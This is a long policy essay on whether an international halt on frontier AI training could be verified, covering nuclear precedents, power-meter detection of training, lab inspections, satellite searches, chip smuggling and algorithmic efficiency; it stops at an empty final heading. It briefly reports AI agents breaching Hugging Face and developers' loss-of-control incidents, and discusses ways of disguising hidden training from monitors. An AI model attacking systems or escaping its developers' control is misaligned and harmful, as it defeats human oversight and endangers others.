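Even if Washington and Beijing agreed to limit AI development, critics doubt that either could tell whether the other was complying. Cold War negotiators had silos to photograph and explosions to detect, whereas a forbidden AI model is a file on a computer. The objection combines four claims:

- Nobody has seen AI do anything like what the bomb did to Hiroshima, so governments don't agree on the danger.
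- Developers need no test explosion or test flight that would give them away.
- Forbidden training and permitted inference run on the same machines.
- AI's military value rises by degrees, while a state either has the bomb or does not.

### Whether governments need a disaster first

In its 2025 essay against nuclear-style governance, AI Frontiers attributes the rules on nuclear weapons to a global consensus that formed because people had seen what the bomb could do. That consensus did not lead quickly to agreement. The Baruch Plan, presented ten months after Hiroshima, failed. The superpowers did not sign a treaty limiting their own tests until 1963, after Castle Bravo and the Cuban missile crisis.

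Governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, before anyone had put one there, and lasers designed to blind soldiers in 1995, before armies had made much use of them. So a ban doesn't strictly require a disaster first. But governments gave up little in either case, and frontier AI is worth far more to them.

The closest thing to a warning about AI came in July 2026, when AI agents breached Hugging Face. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the call in "Pacing the Frontier" for tools to slow development. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) notes that both companies had experienced loss-of-control incidents of their own.

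Governments have done less. The UN call for control of frontier models and the US–Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents both came in September, but neither commits a government to slowing down.

The incidents have therefore been a shared warning only in a weak sense. An American company's models attacked a platform in the United States, so Beijing could regard the breach as an American failure. Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test, by contrast, injured the crew of a Japanese boat and made testing an international issue. Officials can also treat a breach by AI agents as a malfunction and ask companies for better security, whereas the Hiroshima bomb worked as its makers intended.

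Opinion may change quickly if AI incidents get worse, as advocates of a halt expect. But a disaster large enough to convince every government might also be the one that a halt was supposed to prevent.

### A weapon whose value rises by degrees

AI Frontiers compares AI to machine guns, aircraft carriers and combustion engines, which became more useful as they improved. The comparison seems right for today's AI, but it doesn't show that governments couldn't limit AI.

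Governments have often limited weapons whose value grows gradually with their number. The 1922 naval treaty capped battleships by tonnage, and a 1990 treaty capped tanks, artillery and combat aircraft in Europe. Caps on such weapons are even easier to check, because a country gains little from hiding one tank and inspectors don't have to find every one.

Advocates of a halt think that a single superintelligence could be catastrophic, which makes a halt harder to enforce because inspectors would have to catch every one. Critics who think AI's value increases gradually have a good reason to doubt that a halt is needed, but a weaker reason to think that limits would be unenforceable, since a missed violation would matter less.

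*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement that might suit the gradual case. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without capping them. Each might accept this if it expected any lead to be temporary, because avoiding surprise would matter more than keeping its own work secret. If a lead could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to give warning. This agreement would be much weaker than a halt, but it would let the two governments practise many of the same checks.

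### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone can't explain why governments control some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe proposed that two characteristics matter.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It is higher if the military version looks different, if it is made and deployed differently, and if converting a civilian version takes a long time. When distinguishability is low, governments need more monitoring to detect cheating.

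Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. High integration worsens the trade-off between transparency and security because inspectors who come to check one thing can learn about many others, which makes governments more reluctant to let them in.

Vaynman and Volpe combine the two into four predictions:

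| | Military use is easy to tell apart | Military use is hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects for agreement | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Agreement possible if governments rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections | "Dead zone", with little chance of agreement |

They applied this to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed position over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the Americans stopped demanding inspections. Better satellites therefore only partly explain SALT I, since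 the missiles and launch sites they photographed had changed too.

A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and by the 1980s both armies and businesses relied on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But the nuclear industry is fairly separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they didn't raise any wider military concern.

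Vaynman and Volpe place five cases in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, spacecraft since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, and that agreement has no verification system.

This record fits the theory well, but it is not a very demanding test. Vaynman and Volpe judged the characteristics themselves, knowing how each case had turned out. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and their table lists no attempt at an agreement on motor vehicles. The theory is more useful for identifying what would make a treaty difficult than for predicting whether governments will sign one.

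The table below places AI data centres beside three of their cases. The last row is not part of their data.

| Technology | Is forbidden use easy to tell apart? | Is it widely used? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | No | SALT, START and others |
| Nuclear material | No | No | NPT, with inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Yes in the economy, no in armed forces | Biological Weapons Convention, without verification |
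| AI data centres | Partly | Yes | None |

Vaynman and Volpe discuss AI only in their conclusion, where they expect controls on it to face insurmountable challenges because military and civilian systems would differ mainly in their code, and both armies and companies would use AI for almost everything. Daley is a little more hopeful about large computing clusters. He places them between missile silos and biotechnology, because a cluster is a visible industrial site but may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces at once.

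Vaynman and Volpe ask whether outsiders could tell military AI from civilian AI. A halt would also make that distinction unnecessary, because it would prohibit large training runs for either purpose. Inspectors would instead need to tell training from inference and large runs from small ones, which is easier because it depends on what the chips are doing and not on how somebody intends to use the model. Integration would remain a serious problem, since inspectors would still be entering buildings full of other people's secrets.

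### A ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, as Daley points out, so the equipment shows little about what it is being used for. The treaty does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

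The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of its three depositary governments. It then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible.

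The Soviet biological weapons programme was exposed largely because people talked. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. In 1992, President Yeltsin acknowledged that Russia had inherited a programme that broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had been in force for 17 years.

Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating inspections for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley notes that the negotiators also disagreed about commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, so the technology was only one of their problems.

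AI training above a cap would be much harder to hide than the Soviet biological weapons programme was. A biological weapons laboratory can look like any other laboratory, while a very large training run needs thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. The MIRI draft's restrictions on AI research resemble the Soviet case more closely, because a few people with ordinary computers could do some of the forbidden work in any office. For that part of a halt, the precedent is discouraging, and it suggests that protecting whistleblowers may be more useful than any monitoring instrument.

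### Telling training from inference

Developing AI doesn't require an explosion that seismometers on another continent can record. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) also argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while no comparable method can detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does. This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans dangerous models. Under a halt, though, inspectors would only need to detect training, which leaves physical traces close to the machines.

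Arithmetic precision does not reliably distinguish training from inference, because developers have trained large models at low precision, according to MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Electricity use is a more promising sign. During training, a large cluster alternates between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second, so its power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. During inference, requests from users arrive less regularly.

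Researchers tested this idea in three studies in 2026:

- **One chip, examples of training.** Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They trained a classifier on five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. It separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Four attempts to disguise training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. When the classifier had never seen a particular disguise, it still caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of them. For the fourth it caught between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent with an extra rule.
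- **One chip, examples of permitted work only.** Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded what permitted work looks like and flagged anything different. His monitor caught all 188 periods of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours of permitted work. But if the operator runs training while inspectors record the permitted work, the monitor can later miss hidden training and give no sign that it is failing.
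- **A whole data centre, simulated.** Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, modelled a single meter on a site's power supply. The meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

That false-alarm rate would be too high if inspectors judged each five-minute recording separately, because an innocent site would set off about three alarms over the 288 recordings in a day. Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence over time, which cuts false alarms to about one a day per thousand sites. Of eight ways to disguise the rhythm, only one worked well. In its strongest form it hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but the meter still detected 87 percent of such runs within a day. In small-scale tests this disguise also required 93 percent more computing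 to reach the same result.

These results seriously weaken the claim that nobody can tell training from inference, but they don't yet show that a treaty could depend on the method. None of the three studies measured a real cluster of many chips. Some innocent work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, can have a regular rhythm that looks like training. Detecting training also doesn't show how large the run is, and the MIRI draft permits small runs. Inspectors would still need to see logs or visit the site.

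A sensor can also reveal more than inspectors are supposed to learn. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. A slow meter on the whole building's supply would presumably reveal far less than a fast sensor on each chip.

Daley expects this problem to get worse as analysis improves. Even limited records might show a rival how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. Fear of spying would lead governments to restrict access, and the resulting uncertainty would give opponents of the treaty a reason to demand more access. He thinks negotiators can slow this cycle by testing in advance how much each instrument reveals, but he doesn't expect them to stop it.

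### Auditors inside the companies

The human auditors proposed in AI Frontiers' 2026 essay would need none of these instruments. Under the arrangement, called whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could enter the buildings, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing, but they couldn't change anything. Companies already keep many of these records to track their experiments and computing use. Inspectors could use AI to search them for possible violations.

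Human inspectors could check rules that a power meter can't, such as whether a training run was meant to make a model safer or more capable, or whether AI systems were designing their own successors without supervision. The Soviet biological programme also shows how much an insider can reveal. The essay suggests that joint inspection could sustain a slowdown for many years while the two countries developed better ways of checking.

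One objection is that inspectors would learn nearly everything a rival would want to steal. The essay's reply is that these secrets already leak through departing employees, published research and hacking. This is partly true, but stealing secrets takes effort and often yields only some of them. Under whole-lab inspection, each government would receive the other's secrets legally, completely and continuously. The United States would lose more because its companies are ahead. China would have to let foreign officials question its engineers and read their messages, which its government would probably find just as hard to accept.

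The essay points out that Russian and American inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand. But the host country could keep the warheads covered, so inspectors learned how many there were but not how they worked. An inspector who could read an AI company's code would learn how its models work. A closer Cold War equivalent would have been a Soviet officer with a desk at an American weapons laboratory, an arrangement neither side came close to accepting.

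The proposal shows that governments could detect violations at known companies with existing methods, if they were frightened enough to accept the exposure. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, it solves the detection problem through maximum disclosure.

### Data centres that nobody has declared

Auditors and power meters can't help at a site that inspectors don't know about. Large sites are hard to hide because their chips produce so much heat. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the research organisation Epoch AI says it can find them in satellite images by their cooling equipment and estimate their capacity with the help of permits and hardware specifications.

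*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size could reach the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, but would need more than three years to reach 10^27. Satellites are therefore good at finding sites that could quickly go far beyond today's frontier, but poor at finding smaller sites that could still break the cap.

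Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding only about 15 percent of the world's estimated 20.2 million AI chips, though it had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Intelligence agencies and inspectors could do better than researchers who rely on public sources, but they would have to find those chips before the treaty could work.

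Sales records would help, because the number of chips produced minus the number declared should equal the number missing. But an error of half a percent in the count would leave about 100,000 chips unaccounted for. If each was as fast as an H100, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in about four months. Their owner would have to hide around 100 megawatts of power use or spread the chips over ten or more smaller sites, which would slow training and give more people a chance to notice.

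Hiding such a site underwater is possible in principle. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that this would be much harder than other ways of evading a treaty, because the construction would be difficult to conceal. Underground sites are a more realistic worry because they are easier to maintain.

Small sites are a bigger gap. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that its draft agreement did not adequately address training spread across several sites. One cluster of 16 H100s, the largest allowed to go unregistered under the draft, would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but 100 such clusters working together would take about a week if their connections were fast enough. Ordinary internet connections are much slower than those inside a data centre, so the real time would be longer.

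People and paperwork may be better than satellites at finding these sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND with Baker as lead author, recommends using records from data centre suppliers and inspecting suspicious buildings. According to the paper, whistleblower programmes and chip tracking should be useful even if a developer splits its work among small clusters.

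Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the computing needed for a violation falls, searching for hidden sites will stop working before monitoring declared sites or tracking new chips does. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to find only the chips made before the agreement began. A higher cap would also make the search easier, because a violator would need a larger site. But nobody knows at what size training becomes dangerous, so a cap high enough for satellites to enforce might be too high to prevent superintelligence.

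## The objection that AI development is too widely spread

Critics think the chips and know-how behind AI have already spread too far for a treaty to contain. A 2025 AI Frontiers essay against nuclear-style governance bases this objection on excludability, meaning how far the owner of something can deny it to others. Countries with plutonium or enriched uranium can refuse to share it, but the essay argues that AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them across borders, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make the best ones themselves. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and anyone can copy an idea or a trained model.

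### Models that anyone can copy

People can already download models that took more computing to train than MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and the weights of both are public. Weights that companies keep secret may still be stolen. The forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* cites a RAND analysis which found no AI company close to being secure against the most capable governments.

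AI Frontiers concludes that governments have no small set of companies or hardware to control "if one wants to limit consequential uses of AI". That is probably right about uses, but a halt is meant to stop the building of better models, which few organisations can do at the frontier. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, refers to 12 leading AI companies. It puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent.

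Trailing developers also depend heavily on the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese companies distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and read published American research. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so six to seven months is also a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lag.

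This matters for a US–Chinese pause without global enforcement, which Scher and colleagues expect to last a couple of years. Other developers could catch up with a stationary leader fairly easily because its methods keep leaking, but they would be slower to move past it because they would have nobody left to copy.

All this assumes that existing models are safe to leave in circulation. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, would permit inference on today's systems because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers built a catastrophically dangerous system, governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it. If its weights were already public, a halt on training would come too late. The ease of copying models is therefore a reason to stop early, though only weak evidence that stopping is impossible.

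### Chips compared with uranium

Uranium ore is fairly common, and Pakistan and North Korea both mine their own, though AI Frontiers describes nuclear technology as dependent on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. More than a dozen countries have enriched uranium, but the plants that turn ore into bomb material are hard to build, and that is the main reason fissile material can be withheld from other countries. By that standard, advanced chips are easier to withhold than enriched uranium.

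Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory, while Nvidia dominates chip design. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that governments could stop production altogether because there are so few sites. Demand already exceeds what these companies can make. CNAS (2026) reports that chip production has replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new AI computing, and that new factories take years to build.

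*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls stopping the production of AI chips "simple". Monitors would also have to check the factories that kept making phone chips, which it considers feasible. This seems reasonable as engineering, but the politics would be harder because Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would all have to cooperate, and China claims Taiwan.

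AI Frontiers regards the concentration as temporary. ICLE, an American research centre on law and economics, cites evidence that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was selling fairly advanced 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 without any of ASML's best machines. But export controls kept its output to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, when it had planned for hundreds of thousands. So the controls limited the number of chips more than their quality, and frontier training needs very large numbers. A complete Chinese supply chain would be one more set of factories to monitor if China joined a halt, but a much bigger problem if it stayed out.

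The main weakness of the comparison with uranium is that companies have already sold millions of AI chips to private customers, whereas governments kept most weapon-grade uranium at guarded sites.

### What the smuggling cases show

The number of documented chip smuggling cases has grown since AI Frontiers raised the issue. In November 2026 the US Justice and Commerce departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The departments are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* recounts an earlier claim that Megaspeed had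 helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws, and the departments announced no charges against it.

At roughly $31,000 for an H100, the price Scher and colleagues give, $2 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, or 0.3 percent of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. Assembled in one place, those chips could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in under five hours and 10^27 FLOP in six months. Smuggling on that scale would be disastrous for a treaty that has to enforce MIRI's cap, though trivial for one that covers only the largest training runs.

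Chip smugglers use fairly ordinary methods. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes front companies that buy chips legally from American suppliers, using paperwork that names a customer who never takes delivery. A broker in Southeast Asia then reroutes the shipment. This works because American controls focus on the first sale, and most buyers outside China can resell chips without anyone checking where they went. Under a halt, every owner would have to show its chips to inspectors, who would catch a front company at the next count.

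Smuggling under export controls therefore tests a much weaker system than the one advocates want. It does show that cutting off even a known suspect can take months. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Tom's Hardware cites a report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

### The hardwired pause

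In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on how governments could use the chip supply to sustain a pause in frontier training for about ten years. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday summarise the plan, which they call a hardwired pause, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Mint published their essay in English.

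Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Owners would retire their older chips as the new ones arrived. Until then, governments would register the old chips and check that nobody was training on them. Scientists could still use some training-capable chips for declared research at internationally governed sites.

Unlike inference, training requires a chip to calculate how each weight should change and store the new values. Designers can restrict the operations that training needs, or build the weights into the circuit so that the chip can run only one approved model. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026), a paper on chips for sensors, cites reports that the start-up Taalas has made a chip of the second kind, which runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and that AMD bought Taalas in August 2026. That model has only 8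 billion weights, while the largest have hundreds of billions or more, so Taalas's chip is limited evidence for the plan. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that frontier models currently go out of date too quickly for such chips to be a good investment, and that a pause would change this.

The main advantage is a longer breakout time, because a government that expelled the inspectors would first have to make new training chips, whereas under the MIRI draft it could start a large training run the same day.

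The transition to a pause is the weak point. Companies usually write off this kind of equipment over five or six years, so the old chips could last for half of the pause unless governments forced owners to scrap them early. William Fithian told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that governments could find most of the chips through tax records, because a business that spends $10 million on computers wants the tax deduction. This would work for honest businesses, but the smugglers forged their paperwork. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that the pause might not hold without a sufficiently complete census.

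Wesley Holliday said in the same interview that the plan assumes the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is doing so. The plan therefore answers the objection about spread but does not address the political one. According to the plan, the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, and this matters more than anything else in the plan.

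### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

According to Fithian, OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, the run would have used 1.0 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, at least a thousand times MIRI's cap. A run that size would be very hard to hide.

But Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would after n years achieve what took 3^n × 10^24 FLOP at the start. The table shows the multiple 3^n, along with the multiple at a more pessimistic sixfold rate.

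| Years since the cap took effect | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 4 | 81 | 1,296 |
| 6 | 729 | 46,656 |

After four years at the threefold rate, developers could legally match a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, not far below the largest run of 2025. They could match Astra in four years at the sixfold rate, or in a little over six years at the threefold rate, whereas MIRI wants a halt that can last for decades.

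The parties could keep lowering the cap, but after four years of threefold annual gains they would have to set it at 1.2 × 10^22 to permit only models as capable as those it permitted at the start. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unregistered, could do that much training in nine days. With sixfold annual gains, a single H100 could train an equally capable model. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argues that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. This is wrong about a run like Astra's today, but it would become right after enough years of better algorithms.

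Efficiency gains threaten the hardwired pause in the same way. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, it would rise about 59,000-fold, and a run equivalent to Astra's would need only 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 12 days on 16 old H100s. If gains slowed to 1.5-fold a year, efficiency would rise only 58-fold over the decade. The same run would then take about 200 days on 1,000 old H100s, which would be much harder to hide than 16.

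Estimates of how fast AI algorithms are improving vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a finding that the price of a fixed capability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Algorithmic progress at that rate would make any cap unworkable, but the falling price also reflects cheaper hardware, companies' pricing and the practice of spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run. After adjusting for hardware, the paper estimates that algorithmic gains in inference are close to those in training.

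AI companies have been increasing their staff by between almost 100 and 140 percent a year, according to estimates. Recent efficiency gains came from a research workforce that kept doubling and had more and more chips for experiments. A halt would shrink both, so efficiency would probably improve more slowly even if nobody banned the research, although researchers could use existing AI models to help look for improvements.

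### Restricting research

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says governments may need to restrict algorithmic progress, depending on how capable AI has become. The MIRI draft would restrict it from the start, because MIRI does not want to rely on gains slowing by themselves. The draft's precedent is the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which people who leaked weapons information to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

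The secrecy came too late to stop the Soviet Union, the main rival. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the bomb project, had given it the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. The act also cut off Britain, which had helped with the wartime project, but Britain still tested its own bomb in 1952. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began an experiment in which young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb from published sources. Within about three years they had a design that weapons experts judged credible. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

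Secrecy about bomb designs did not have to work well, because anyone who learned a design still needed the fissile material. Better designs reduced the amount of plutonium a bomb needed, but only by a limited factor. Better training algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability, and nobody knows how far the reductions can go. An AI halt would therefore depend more on its research restrictions than nuclear arms control depended on the 1946 secrecy rules.

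The 1946 act stopped people from sharing weapons research but let the government's own laboratories continue it, whereas the MIRI draft would stop AI research itself, including in government laboratories. A ban on research is in one way easier to police, because a published paper or an unexpectedly good model would be evidence of a violation. It would also end the open publication through which most improvements now spread.

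Some secret work would certainly continue, but a research ban could still be useful. By the arithmetic above, a violator would need roughly 16 chips after ten years with threefold gains, and roughly 1,000 with 1.5-fold gains. A ban that drove most researchers into other work could plausibly slow gains that much. It would not hold off superintelligence for decades if a government kept a good team working in secret.

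### How nuclear technology leaked

Governments tried to control nuclear equipment as well as knowledge, but some of it spread anyway. A group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, began meeting in 1971 to agree on which goods should trigger IAEA safeguards. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters, including France, which had not joined the NPT, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group published its guidelines in 1978 and extended them to dual-use goods in 1992, after inspectors learned how much Iraq had bought.

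Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got round these controls for decades. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and ran its enrichment programme. His buyers ordered components piece by piece from European firms, because the early control lists covered whole centrifuges but left out many of the parts. From 1987 his network sold designs and equipment to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya, using front companies in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. The recent chip cases closely resemble this.

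The network collapsed after American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port in October 2003. Libya gave up its programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

The controls still did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Pakistan needed roughly a decade to get from stolen designs to a usable weapon. Libya spent years and a lot of money but never ran a working enrichment plant. Iran received its first designs in 1987 and has no known bomb. North Korea has the bomb, but it made its first ones from plutonium, with little need for Khan's help.

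Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues from the nuclear record against an AI treaty. It counts four more nuclear-armed countries since governments ratified the NPT and credits American power with most of the restraint. The count is slightly unfair, because Israel probably had a weapon before the treaty entered into force in 1970. Free Beacon has a point about American protection, but supplier controls also slowed countries that had no protector, including Libya and Iran.

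Slow, partial control was enough for the NPT because the treaty could survive a few failures and each new bomb programme took years. Whether it would be enough for AI depends mainly on how much computing a violator needs. As long as training beyond the frontier takes 100,000 chips, controls as imperfect as the nuclear ones would probably work, since a violator would have to smuggle several billion dollars' worth of chips to one place and run them for months unnoticed.

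The same controls would fail if a violator needed only a few hundred chips. They would also fail faster than they did with A. Q. Khan's customers, who still had to build an enrichment plant and learn to run it after they received the designs. A developer who already had the chips could use a leaked algorithm within days. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology for about 16 years before governments broke it up, even though Western intelligence agencies had been watching him since the 1970s.

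## The objection that AI is too valuable commercially

Critics doubt that governments would want to control training chips, even if they could, because AI makes too much money. The nuclear powers limited weapons they hoped never to use, whereas governments that agreed to a halt would give up better products that people want to buy, and the revenue and growth they expect from them.

The objection concerns more than the size of the market. A country can run reactors without building a bomb, so nuclear negotiators could restrict bombs while promoting reactors. With AI, the next commercial model may also be the next step towards superintelligence, in which case a treaty could not stop that step without also stopping the commercial model.

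### How much money is involved

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September.

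Investment is far larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. Some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but most goes on chips and data centres.

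Nuclear power looks small by comparison. AI Frontiers puts it at less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and the actual share is only 4 or 5 percent, though nuclear plants supply about 9 percent of the world's electricity. The world invests about $70 billion a year in nuclear power, roughly a tenth of what those four companies are spending.

Nuclear plants generate around 2,700 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would sell for more than $200 billion at $80 a megawatt-hour. That is about three times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Other AI companies also have substantial revenue, but AI's commercial value still lies mostly in what investors expect it to earn.

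Governments once had similar expectations of nuclear power. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but the country ended up with 104. So the governments that negotiated the NPT thought nuclear power would be one of the main industries of the future, and they had more at stake than its modest share of electricity today suggests.

### Whether an industry can be counted and capped

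Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, call AI arms control a "category error". Arms control counts and caps weapons, but they see AI as a general-purpose capability, with countries competing over its industrial inputs of computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. They claim that inspections and ceilings cannot work on computing time, model weights or engineers. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing the "category error" claim, though they supplied some of the ideas and edited the text.

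The claim is too strong. The 1922 naval treaty limited what shipyards could build, and the INF Treaty placed foreign monitors at factory gates. Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to deny China chips, cloud computing and chipmaking tools, and think it could keep control of these chokepoints for up to ten years. To do that, American officials would need to know how many chips exist and who has them. That knowledge is also most of what a cap on training requires. Dodge and Hochberg admit that nobody polices the chokepoints rigorously enough today, and lax enforcement would weaken their plan as much as it would weaken a treaty.

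The objectors have a better point about competition. A nuclear power can have enough weapons to be sure of retaliating, so Washington and Moscow could agree on a number. No company reaches a point where more revenue is useless, and neither will a government that sees AI as the basis of its economy. Both would therefore always want more than a cap on the whole AI industry allowed.

But a halt only caps the size of training runs, and companies remain free to find new customers for the models they have. Most of the economic argument is about how much that freedom is worth.

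### What a halt would keep and what it would forgo

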